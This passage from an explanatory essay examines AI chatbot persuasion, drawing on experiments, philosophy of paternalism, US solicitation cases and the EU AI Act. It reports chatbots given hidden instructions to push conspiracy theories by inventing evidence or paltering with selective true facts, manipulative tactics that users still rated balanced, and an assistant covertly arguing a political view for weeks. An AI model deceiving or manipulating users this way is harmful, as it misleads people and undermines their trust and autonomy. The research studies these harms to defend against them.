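| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
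| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be truthful, these models were about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. But large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a person's theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people in that group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the chatbot argued for the theory.

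Participants could send up to ten messages, but they typically sent four or five, totalling about 120 words. The chatbots averaged between 820 and 2,580 words per conversation. Participants mostly made little use of the chance to question the chatbot, even though the consent form had warned them that the information might be inaccurate. The experiments can't show what a determined questioner would have achieved.

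The misleading chatbots didn't make a bad impression either. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that promoted their theory 6.2 out of 10 for giving them new information, and the one that argued against the theory 5.1. They also found the promoting chatbot's arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and considered the two about equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar results. But in the article's analysis of all four experiments, overall ratings favoured the chatbots that argued against the theories, and the article doesn't explain the conflict. The only safe conclusion seems to be that good ratings don't show that a chatbot is honest.

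Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and hardly changed how well it debunked theories. The rise was smaller partly because GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points.

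When the version barred from lying did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the version that could lie. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which the model picks suggestive facts and leaves out their context instead of inventing evidence. A user who checked every sentence would have found little wrong. Even among conversations with the versions that could lie, the most accurate quarter raised belief by about 11 points.

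Paltering can also do more damage as developers train a model to please people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how advice from an AI shopping assistant harmed users' decisions. It reports that training on human feedback nearly doubled the harm from paltering, which became more damaging than unverified claims, empty rhetoric or vague wording.

GPT-5.2's own behavior was the most effective protection in these experiments. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence, as they did Claude, Gemini and Grok. But when they told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average. This is encouraging about what developers can achieve, but users can't tell from a chat window whether their model behaves this way.

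Corrections also worked well. After the promoting conversations, participants read that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the whole earlier conversation, including the hidden instructions, and it rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The damage was therefore reversible, at least when the correction came minutes later from a system with the full record. The hoax group's visitors would get no such correction, and rebutting false claims would be less effective against a case built from true ones.

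People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Conversations that argued against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted a theory raised that proportion by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could have been due to chance. With Gemini, there was no detectable increase. Perhaps people remember that readers might challenge a public post.

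The four experiments show that a chatbot can spread false beliefs in conversation. They don't show that it does so better than a leaflet or article making the same claims, because none of them included one.

### Manipulative tactics and their effects

The Google DeepMind evaluation of March 2026 included a comparison with one-way messaging and measured a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues treat these as two different harms because an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong them without changing their mind.

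They measured the tendency by the share of replies that contained manipulative tactics, which on policy questions was 30.3% with instructions to use them and 8.8% without. To measure the effect, they looked at people who had started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the printed-style cards, and counted how many crossed to its side:

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
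|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The manipulative chatbot persuaded significantly more people than the other chatbot only on health. On policy questions, it used far more tactics but had no clear advantage. People's actions changed less than their beliefs. On policy, both chatbots made people somewhat more likely to sign a petition than the cards did, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance.

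The counts of manipulative tactics are approximate. Human raters judged the language model that did the counting to be right on only 57% of deliberately difficult examples, although it did much better on clear ones. More importantly, the tactics it counted did not include leaving out evidence. Both chatbots argued one side throughout, as did the cards, so a conversation could have a low rate of manipulative tactics and still be thoroughly one-sided.

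Participants didn't seem to notice that the chatbots had been instructed to advocate one side. After discussing a policy question, they rated how far the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.7 for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the manipulative one, both above the midpoint. The researchers had barred participants from leaving the browser window, so participants again had to judge the chatbot from the conversation alone.

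### What a leaflet's reader can do

Unlike someone reading the hoax group's leaflet, a chatbot user can ask for a source, ask what a confusing sentence means, and find out what the group would say about the rocks. She can also ask the chatbot for the best case against its own position, although a chatbot instructed to mislead may give her a weak one.

But the leaflet's text can't change when a reader finds an error in it. If she discovers that the claim about radio signals is false, the claim is still on the page, and she can count it against everything else the group has printed. When the woman points out the same error to the chatbot, it may apologise smoothly and move on to a different argument, or cite a source that doesn't exist. If she mentions the rocks, her question reveals a gap in the chatbot's case, which it can then fill with an explanation that isn't in the leaflet.

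A reader can also compare the leaflet with one from the museum. A chatbot user can similarly give the transcript to a second chatbot run by a different operator. This resembles the corrections that Costello and colleagues used, except that the user can't supply the first chatbot's hidden instructions. Both methods add a source with a reason to point out what the first left out, which questioning a single source can't do.

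Research on how to supervise AI systems supports this remedy. In these experiments, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing from either one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, or two who argue against each other. The guidelines for judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggest that a judge with only one adviser ask about the parts of the reasoning that seem flawed. This is sensible advice, but a judge who follows it may miss what the adviser left out, because an omission won't look like a flaw.

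An opponent who knows the subject exposes a misleading adviser better than questioning does. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from one person. Dishonest human advisers deceived them 40% of the time. The AI advisers were easier to catch, but only because models in 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges were wrong in 22% of sessions with one AI adviser and 12% of AI debates. Advisers arguing for wrong answers often quoted selectively from a text and avoided the passages that would have refuted them.

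A single adviser can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. The adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and it tended to raise people's confidence in either case. When it agreed with what people already thought, their accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. Debate led to more accurate judgements and to confidence that better matched people's accuracy.

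If the hoax group's leaflet and the museum's lay side by side on a table, the woman could learn about both the tapes and the rocks without already knowing that either was worth asking about. The two leaflets wouldn't quite be a debate, because neither side would have to answer the other.

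## When offering someone reasons is itself disrespectful

People sometimes resent being given good arguments, and several philosophers think they can be right to. Suppose the museum's chatbot gives the woman a full and accurate account of the evidence for the moon landings and tells her that it is trying to change her mind. Many philosophers would find nothing to object to. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill, who opposed compelling people for their own good, counted reasoning and persuading among the permissible ways of influencing them.

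### A father's statistics

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be a form of paternalism, which roughly means interfering with people for their own good. In Tsai's main example, Peter learns that law schools and philosophy PhD programmes have accepted his daughter Claire, and he doubts that she will weigh everything she should. Although she has another month to decide, he presents her that same evening with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind. Galley (2026) quotes and disputes this example in *The Ethics of Persuasion*.

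Peter's figures may all be correct, and Claire can still choose philosophy. Tsai nevertheless thinks Peter treats her objectionably, because of three things in combination: he acts out of distrust in her ability to gather and weigh evidence, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes before she has had a chance to think the choice through herself. If she then chooses law, the decision is less fully hers. Peter probably would not have insulted her by giving the same statistics if she had asked for them.

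Debunking chatbots resemble Peter in some ways. Their operators build them because they doubt that believers will sort out the evidence unaided, and a chatbot instructed to hold its position is as closed to persuasion as he is. But Claire is choosing how to live, while the woman's welfare hardly depends on whether the 1969 moon landing happened. *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* (Bondy, 2024) describes her case better. Bondy argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes in someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. Suppose the woman has set up a lamp and some toy astronauts in her garage to work out how the shadows should fall. A chatbot that explained the shadows before she had finished would take away her chance to work them out herself, even if everything it told her was true.

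Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, and one obvious shortcoming is that Peter refuses to listen. If that refusal explains what is wrong with his behaviour, Tsai has shown that a defective kind of persuasion is disrespectful, which is less surprising. This is a good defence of rational persuasion at its best, but not of a chatbot that doesn't listen either.

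*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts Tsai's main conclusion for a different reason. It argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, not because it damages the value of her life, as Tsai claims. The two explanations could lead to different verdicts. Suppose the museum considers the woman highly intelligent but misinformed, and keeps sending her arguments after she has asked it to stop. It is acting against her will, though it shows little distrust of her reasoning.

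This second explanation is easier to apply to chatbots than the first. Outsiders can't easily discover what an operator thinks of its users, but the operator can ask a user whether she wants an argument.

### The insult of saying nothing

Galley starts from the opposite premise, that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, gets talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready for his lecture, but he decides that Rebecca can't reason about it and says nothing.

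Galley thinks David's silence is paternalistic because David offers his audience reasons that he withholds from Rebecca, having decided for her that she couldn't use them. On Galley's view, David should instead assume that she has made a mistake she can correct, such as relying on poor sources. Galley doesn't think everyone must argue all the time. If David had kept quiet because he was tired or wanted to drink his coffee, Rebecca couldn't accuse him of paternalism.

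Galley replies to Tsai that people can distrust, convey distrust and intrude to different degrees. Every persuader must think the other person has missed something, or there would be no point in speaking. But a persuader who relies on reasons must also trust the other person to follow them. If Peter had thought that Claire might have overlooked one article, offered it tentatively and listened to her answer, he would have given her reasons without insulting her.

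The debunking experiments support Galley on one point, since many believers whom David might have written off did respond to evidence. Galley's argument is about moral questions and the factual evidence that bears on them, so it doesn't strictly cover the moon landings. Still, a space museum that answered everyone's questions except those of hoax believers would insult them in much the same way.

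Galley also describes a kind of persuasion that has an "authoritative air." The persuader expects the other person to understand the reasons but leaves her no room to reply, as if telling her to stop arguing and think about what she has heard. A leaflet doesn't have this fault merely because it leaves no room for a reply. Its readers don't expect an answer, and it doesn't tell them to stop arguing. A chatbot that invites objections and then repeats its first answer seems worse in this respect.

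### What a belief does for the person who holds it

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall is more pessimistic than Galley. Marshall agrees that persuasion can express respect, and favours it on the whole, but argues that on many political topics it is prima facie disrespectful, meaning that it is disrespectful unless something else about the situation removes the disrespect.

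The argument assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as friendship or self-image. It also assumes that they or their friends regard those beliefs as evidence that they reason well. Marshall extends the argument to some beliefs that aren't strictly political, and the woman's could be one of them. Suppose most of her friends come from a moon-hoax forum, where people admire her analysis of the photographs. Anyone who tries to change her mind has three options:

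- **Ignore the friendships** and discuss only the photographs. Marshall calls this insensitive, because it interferes with something she is doing for good personal reasons and takes no account of what she could lose.
- **Mention the friendships**, by telling her that she believes in the hoax because of the forum. This is uncivil, because it attacks her standing as someone who can weigh evidence.
- **Work around the friendships** without mentioning them, for example by telling her a story that makes leaving the forum feel less frightening. This is manipulative, because it uses her attachments like puppet strings.

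Marshall's main example of the manipulative option is a form of deep canvassing in which campaigners exchange personal stories with voters. These conversations last about ten minutes and can shift opinions by several percentage points for months. The canvassers say which group they represent, but they don't disclose that they are trained to lower people's defences. They also seem open-minded while working towards a fixed result.

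The original debunking chatbot did something similar, though its system prompt had only asked for a conversation in which people could "reflect on, and change, their beliefs." Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that it often used techniques associated with motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflective listening. An operator could probably drop most of these techniques, since the inform-only version used them much less and did just as well, but the chatbot would then risk being insensitive in Marshall's terms.

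How often the problem arises depends on how many people hold their beliefs mainly for personal reasons. Marshall admits that nobody knows the proportion, and that some of the relevant psychology may not replicate. The debunking results suggest that the proportion is smaller than one might fear, but the effect was much weaker among people who considered their theory extremely important, and they are the people Marshall has in mind. Marshall also counts choosing what to read and whom to talk to as ways of maintaining a belief, so someone might respond sensibly to evidence in a paid experiment but avoid it otherwise.

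In Marshall's view, fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect in an attempt to persuade someone, whereas good consequences can only outweigh it, leaving the persuader with something to apologise for. Marshall imagines someone sitting at a public booth with a sign that calls the moon landing a hoax and challenges people to change the sitter's mind. A passer-by who takes up the challenge is hardly being insensitive. But the invitation wouldn't excuse a skilled persuader who demolished the sitter's whole worldview while ignoring signs of devastation, because the sitter agreed to an argument and may not have realised how much was at stake.

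People can also withdraw consent partway through. Wardle and colleagues quote a participant who told the debunking chatbot, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." If unwelcome persuasion is wrong because it goes against someone's will, a chatbot should treat a message like that as a request to stop, regardless of any instructions to persuade.

### Good reasons from the wrong person

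Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, also think that giving reasons can be wrong. To avoid the objection that their examples aren't really rational persuasion, they begin with a strict set of conditions. Influence that meets all four counts as rational persuasion:

1. The persuader causes someone to adopt an attitude, such as a belief.
2. The persuader does this only by giving her reasons for it.
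3. She adopts the attitude because she recognises some of those reasons.
4. The persuader intends all of this.

A reason here must be a fact that really supports the attitude, and the persuader must state it openly, which excludes threats, bribes and subliminal images. The third condition excludes accidental changes of mind. If someone phones a friend to warn her that her mobile is insecure, and she decides to replace it because the call sounds so bad, the argument hasn't persuaded her. The fourth condition concerns intention. Mitchell and Douglas hold that anyone who sets out to persuade a group intends to persuade each member, so the museum could meet this condition without ever having heard of the woman.

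They then list five features that can make influence wrong, and argue that each can occur even when all four conditions hold. The influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, or harm her. Or the persuader may lack standing, meaning it isn't their place to speak.

Mitchell and Douglas illustrate standing with the example of Bertha, who has just learned she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, has good arguments for one option and offers them without being asked. If Alice speaks up straight away, she disrupts Bertha's own thinking. If she waits until Bertha has made an appointment, she implies that Bertha has already chosen badly, which they consider even more disrespectful. A close friend might be entitled to say the same things.

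Tsai explains in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* why friends have more latitude. People show their weaknesses to friends they trust, so a friend's worry is based on something they chose to reveal. They often know the friend's weaknesses too. A chatbot may learn as much about the woman as her friend knows, but only she reveals her weaknesses in that exchange.

Standing also depends on the subject. A space museum has a good claim to speak about Apollo, since explaining spaceflight to strangers is its job, but not about the woman's quarrel with her family. Debunking a belief about the Moon is therefore much easier to defend than advising someone about a pregnancy, even if both chatbots are equally accurate.

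Mitchell and Douglas think five features of the internet make wrongful persuasion more common, more serious or more widespread:

- It holds so much material that anyone can assemble an impressive case for a falsehood.
- It connects persuaders to huge numbers of people.
- It delivers messages almost instantly.
- It can direct them precisely at the people most likely to respond.
- It makes people less inhibited than they are face to face.

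In their online version of the example, Alice is a celebrity whom Bertha follows. Software infers from Bertha's browsing that she may be pregnant and shows her Alice's videos before she has asked anyone for advice. They base this partly on a real case in which a supermarket inferred a teenager's pregnancy and its coupons revealed it to her family.

They were writing mainly about posts and adverts. A chatbot that approaches people uninvited could be worse, because it can adapt its arguments to each reply.

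Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies that the wrong comes from the setting. If so, an explanation of the missing stars might be harmless on the museum's website but objectionable in a social media feed targeted at likely hoax believers. This seems plausible for standing and timing, but it wouldn't explain Claire's case, since her father insulted her offline.

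### A sign for everyone

Bertha's case suggests that persuasion is more insulting when someone has singled a person out for it. Similarly, Turner (2024) argues in *Paternalism at a Distance* that laws requiring seat belts or taxing sugary drinks are less likely to stigmatise anyone than the state's decision that a particular person needs help, because they apply to everyone. They also avoid an awkward relationship between the helper and the helped.

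Turner adds that people resent a peer who claims to manage life better than they do, but the state as an institution isn't a peer: "The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts." Tsai similarly observes that an official who announces that Americans need to save more money is less insulting than an in-law who says it to you.

For the museum, this favours a sign over a chatbot that singles out believers. Suppose the museum puts up a panel headed "Why are there no stars?" beside its Apollo photographs. The woman can read it next to the retired engineer, and nobody will know which of them had doubts. By contrast, a chatbot that asks her to rate her belief out of 100 and then tries to lower the number treats her as someone to be corrected.

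The sign could lose this advantage through its tone. A heading like "Myths that fool the gullible" would insult every believer in the room. Turner similarly warns that governments must not think they are better than people, although they may think they can do better for them.

The comparison is only an analogy, because Turner is discussing laws and taxes, which people can't ignore as they can a sign. A chatbot can also be both close and distant, since it may single the woman out but isn't her peer and can't cite its own record of good judgement when correcting her. Some people may therefore find correction from software easier to accept.

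Wardle and colleagues found that some participants who resisted the debunking chatbot dismissed it as naive, and one complained, "I can't argue with a computer." Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots, so they saw people they distrusted behind the software.

Turner is answering the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who argues that general policies can be disrespectful because they ignore differences between people. Quong's point partly applies here too, since a panel about stars doesn't help a visitor who is worried about radiation.

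But the museum can learn about her worry without singling her out. It can put up the sign for everyone and add a line inviting questions, so she decides whether to reveal her doubts. The sign is the more respectful format for people who haven't asked for an argument, but giving it again to someone who has asked about radiation would show her little respect.

### Three ways to meet a debunking chatbot

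A chatbot is easiest to defend when the woman opens one labelled "Argue with us about the moon landings." She has chosen the subject, the opponent and the moment, so the museum isn't acting against her will or really intruding as Peter did. The museum might still think too little of her, but she has asked to hear its case.

Consenting to persuasion does not mean consenting to every form of it. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post their opinions and ask others to change their minds. Wardle and colleagues condemn researchers who used AI chatbots to persuade people there, without permission and against the forum's rules. Members had invited persuasion, but not by undisclosed chatbots in a secret experiment.

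Someone who agrees to an argument also hasn't necessarily agreed to how the record of it will be kept or used. Unlike a leaflet, a debunking dialogue can record personal remarks about health or politics. Wardle and colleagues warn that such details may identify people even after researchers remove their names. The museum should therefore tell visitors, before they start typing, what it keeps.

Now suppose the woman types "why no stars in moon photos" into a search engine, which offers her the chatbot. Mitchell and Douglas suggest that someone who seeks information signals that she is ready for advice, so the chatbot would no longer be speaking too soon. It could still lack the right relationship with her to discuss an intimate subject, but that is hardly a problem with moon photos.

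However, she searched for information and may not want an argument. A link labelled "Ask the museum about this" lets her choose whether to start a conversation. A chat window that opens by itself and asks why she doubts the landings assumes she does because of what she searched for, when she might be a teacher preparing a lesson. An ordinary web page could answer her question without guessing what she believes.

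Searching has another weakness. Marin gives the example of someone looking for a healthier diet who finds rival camps that both cite scientific studies. Since she can't judge between them, she may side with whichever reaches her first. A search company that placed a persuasive chatbot above every other result would be making that choice for her. On a disputed question, links to both sides would serve her better.

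An ordinary assistant that starts arguing is the hardest of these cases to defend. Suppose the woman is planning a trip to Florida with one and mentions that she'll skip the Kennedy Space Center because the Moon landings were faked. She has only asked for help with hotels. If the assistant responds with three rounds of evidence, it acts like Alice, except that the woman may depend on it for her email and find it hard to walk away. She may also feel close to it. Mitchell and Douglas discuss one-sided attachments to celebrities, which make unsolicited advice more persuasive without giving the celebrity any more right to offer it. Something similar could happen with an assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

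Saying nothing isn't obviously better. An assistant designed to humour people who believe the moon landings were a hoax would be treating them as David treated Rebecca, and one that agreed with her would be misleading her. It could say in one sentence that the evidence shows astronauts landed on the moon, offer to explain, and return to the hotels. If she then asked for the evidence, she would have invited the conversation.

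It shouldn't return to the subject next week while helping her with a recipe. The assistant that quietly argued about basic income for eight weeks had instructions to do much the same. Terms of service that let the assistant "share relevant perspectives" wouldn't make this acceptable, because agreeing to them isn't informed consent to a campaign against a particular belief. Many countries restrict uninvited sales calls even when the product is good, and a similar restraint seems reasonable here.

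If Rebecca told her assistant that she planned to refuse every vaccine for her baby, the child's interests would be a strong reason to raise the evidence even though she hadn't asked. On Marshall's view, harm to others can outweigh the disrespect of offering unrequested reasons, but the disrespect remains, so the assistant should still be brief and tactful.

At present, the companies that write the system prompts largely decide which subjects are serious enough to justify challenging users' beliefs unasked. Wardle and colleagues call for an independent advisory board to help assess the ethics of trying to persuade people on different topics. They have research in mind, but everyday assistants need such a board at least as much, because their users haven't signed up for a study. The board couldn't consent on users' behalf, but it could make companies explain publicly why a belief was worth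 challenging in people who had only asked for help with something else.

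## How law and company rules treat conversation and published messages

Some laws, and rules that some developers have published, limit how companies can use chatbots to persuade people. American law offers the most direct comparison of conversation and written messages. In several cases about professionals seeking clients, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether talking to someone threatens free choice more than sending the same offer in writing, and it decided that it does when the professional is a lawyer.

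### The lawyer at the hospital bed

In February 1974, an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car accident and visited the driver, Carol McClintock, who was 18 and lying in traction in hospital. He offered to represent her. She wanted to ask her parents first, but soon signed a contract that gave him a third of whatever she recovered. Ohralik also made an uninvited visit to her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, also 18, on the day Holbert came home from hospital. He told her that the McClintocks' insurance might pay her up to $12,500 and offered to take her case. Holbert said she didn't really understand what was going on, then answered "O.K." When her mother tried to cancel the agreement the next day, Ohralik insisted that it was binding.

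Ohio suspended Ohralik from practising law. He argued that his visits served the same purpose as a lawyer's newspaper advert, which the Constitution protects, because both told people about their rights and how to find a lawyer. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), the US Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that readers of an advert are free to act on it or not, whereas a lawyer in the room can press for an immediate answer, without time to compare or reflect. The lawyer may also present only one side, with nobody else there to present the other. The Court noted too that lawyers are trained in persuasion and that the two young women Ohralik visited were injured and distressed.

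The Court also reasoned that usually only the lawyer and the client witness such a conversation, so it is hard to prove afterwards what happened. States could therefore forbid this kind of approach without having to prove that it had harmed a particular person.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Ohio could discipline Ohralik, but pointed out that Ohralik's tip about the insurance was apparently correct. The people who know least about their legal rights lose the most if lawyers can't approach them. Ohio's rules partly allowed for this by letting lawyers give uninvited advice and barring them only from taking paid work that resulted from it. By the same reasoning, a museum that corrects a stranger's mistake unasked is easier to defend if it isn't doing so to sell her a membership.

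*Ohralik* concerned a business deal, and American law protects commercial speech less than other speech. On the same day, the Court protected a lawyer who had told a woman that the American Civil Liberties Union would represent her for free. So *Ohralik* doesn't imply that a state could stop anyone from arguing about the moon landings. It is useful here for its account of why live persuasion is dangerous.

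### A letter in a drawer

Ten years later, the Court considered a letter that a Kentucky lawyer wanted to send to people facing foreclosure. It warned that they might be about to lose their homes and urged, "Call NOW, don't wait." The state's advertising commission didn't find the letter false or misleading, but Kentucky banned letters aimed at people a lawyer knew needed legal help. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the Court struck down the ban by six votes to three.

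Kentucky had argued that a homeowner facing foreclosure may be too overwhelmed to judge an offer sensibly. The Court replied that she would be just as overwhelmed when reading a newspaper advert. It asked whether the format gave lawyers a serious chance to exploit her condition, and concluded that "the mode of communication makes all the difference." She doesn't have to answer a letter immediately and can set it aside for later or throw it away. A state can also require lawyers to file copies, so that officials can read what recipients read.

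Even the majority admitted that a personalised letter is more likely to mislead. It might make the homeowner think that the lawyer knows her case well, or that her problem is worse than it is. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, added that such letters are harder to ignore and seem to express personal concern. She also argued that other lawyers rarely see them, so senders have less reason to stay honest to protect their reputations. These objections fit a chatbot better than a form letter, because a chatbot's replies actually draw on what the user has said and other people seldom see them.

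The Court has also recognised the value of live conversation. Scott Fane, an accountant, built his practice in New Jersey by making unsolicited phone calls to business executives. When he moved to Florida, a state rule prohibited such calls. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court decided that Florida couldn't apply the rule to accountants seeking business clients. It reasoned that conversation lets a buyer evaluate the seller, ask about details and compare the offer with the alternatives.

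Fane's prospects also had defences that Holbert lacked. They were experienced executives who could hang up if they weren't interested. Those who met him did so in their own offices at a time they chose, usually already had an accountant to compare him with, and checked references before hiring anyone. The Court added that an accountant's training stresses independence, whereas a lawyer's stresses advocacy. Florida had also produced no studies, or even anecdotes, showing that accountants' calls led to fraud or undue pressure.

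O'Connor dissented here too, arguing that professionals can overawe people through expertise as well as training in argument. That seems to fit a chatbot that makes factual claims faster than anyone can check them. Still, the two cases together suggest a sensible rule: whether a live conversation threatens someone's choice depends on who is talking, how vulnerable the listener is and how easily she can stop to think.

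### Three days to reconsider

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, dealt with door-to-door selling differently. Its 1972 cooling-off rule lets buyers cancel a sale but doesn't stop anyone from knocking or talking. The FTC explains that buyers have until midnight of the third business day to cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason. The seller must tell the buyer about this right and provide two copies of a cancellation form. The rule covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms.

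The cooling-off rule applies even if the buyer invited the salesperson. This implies that someone who has agreed to hear a sales pitch may still need time away from the seller. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed the rule in *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), the Iowa attorney general's office commented that door-to-door sellers rarely give people a day to think and then come back for the answer. All ten organisations that commented, including two door-to-door sellers, wanted to keep the rule.

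The rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone. A chatbot could therefore talk someone into an expensive purchase online without the rule applying. The rule also only loosely follows the distinction between conversation and writing, since it exempts telephone sales even though a seller can be as insistent by phone as in person.

A similar delay could apply to whatever a persuader wants people to do next, even though they can't return a belief for a refund. If the museum hoped that visitors would donate after talking with its chatbot, it could email them a link the next day. It would probably collect less, but donors would have had a night to think about it.

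### Which dangers a chatbot shares

Some of the Court's reasons apply to software better than others, and how they apply depends on whether the software is a chat window on a museum's website or an assistant someone speaks with every day.

| Danger in the solicitation cases | A text chatbot that she can close | A voice, or an assistant she has used for years |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader's presence makes it hard to refuse | Mostly absent, since nobody is in the room | Stronger: cutting off a friendly voice can feel rude, and leaving an assistant may mean losing help with her email |
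| The persuader demands an immediate answer | Mostly absent, unless the chatbot invents a deadline | Stronger with a voice, because silence is awkward and she can't scroll back |
| A skilled persuader faces a layperson | Present | Present |
| The approach comes when she is vulnerable | Unlikely if she opened the chat, though she may reveal distress as she types | More likely, because the assistant is there on her worst days and may remember them |
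| Nobody else sees what happens | Present, although the operator can keep a complete record | Present, with far more conversation for anyone to review |

The museum's text chatbot is closer to the Kentucky letter than to Ohralik's visit in how much pressure it puts on the woman and how easily she can leave. She can leave a message unanswered for a week, and the dropouts from the debunking dialogues show that people do quit conversations with chatbots.

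The comparison with a letter is weaker when it comes to reflection. She can take time to reflect, but the speed of the replies discourages her from doing so.

The table's suggestions about voice and long use are inferred from the Court's reasoning. The persuasion experiments described so far used typed conversations, and most lasted minutes. Long use may not make everything worse. In *Edenfield*, the Court thought the hope of repeat business gave accountants a reason to behave well. A company that sells an assistant by subscription has a similar reason not to be caught manipulating its customers. But an accountant keeps clients partly by getting their accounts right, and clients eventually find out whether the accounts were right, while an assistant may keep users by agreeing with them.

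### What European law prohibits and requires

The EU's AI Act applies different rules to the use of manipulative techniques and to failing to say that a system is an AI. Article 5(1)(a), which deals with manipulation, prohibits a practice only when all of these elements are present:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This can include the museum as well as the company that built the model.
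2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

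If the museum called its chatbot a neutral guide but secretly instructed it to change visitors' minds, that might count as a deceptive technique. The museum still wouldn't be breaking this law, because coming to believe that astronauts landed on the Moon is hardly a decision and harms nobody. A chatbot that used false urgency to push someone into risky investments would be much more likely to meet all five conditions. The Act is less clear about failed attempts, because the third condition mentions aims while the fourth requires a decision.

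Article 5's harm test makes its prohibition much narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. On those accounts, a persuader can wrong someone by deceiving her into a true belief or a harmless purchase. A legislature has good reasons not to punish every such wrong, but complying with Article 5 doesn't show that a company respects its users' autonomy.

Article 50 contains the duty of disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users are clearly informed, by the start of the interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. No notice is needed where this is already obvious, and there is a limited exception for law enforcement. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the duty covers voice assistants,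 companion devices and AI agents as well as chatbots, but not simple automated replies that follow fixed rules. If the museum developed its own chatbot and ran it under its own name, it would count as the provider.

Disclosure rules are looser for published text. If an AI wrote the museum's leaflet, the museum would have to disclose this only if it published the leaflet to inform people about a matter of public interest. Even then, it wouldn't have to if a person had reviewed the text and someone held editorial responsibility for it. A chatbot's provider has no such exemption. The difference makes some sense, because a curator can read a leaflet before it is published but can't approve each reply a chatbot writes during a conversation.

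The ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 50, which sets transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that it extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibited practices. Another law firm, Goodwin, writes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the amendment did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

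The European Commission lists preventing manipulation at scale and upholding personal autonomy among the purposes of Article 50. Yet the article requires companies to disclose only that a system is an AI, not what it is for. "You are chatting with an AI" would be an adequate notice whether the system prompt told the chatbot to answer impartially, argue for the landings or sell tickets. Article 5 prohibits certain techniques but doesn't require anyone to declare an aim either. The notice might even make some people easier to persuade, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking with an AI.

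A rule about aims could be short. If an operator has instructed a chatbot to change people's minds, the rule might require it to disclose that, and the subject, before the conversation starts. The museum could comply with one line above the chat window. The rule would be harder to apply to a general assistant whose training favours some conclusions without anyone having chosen them, because its developer might have no aim to declare.

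### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

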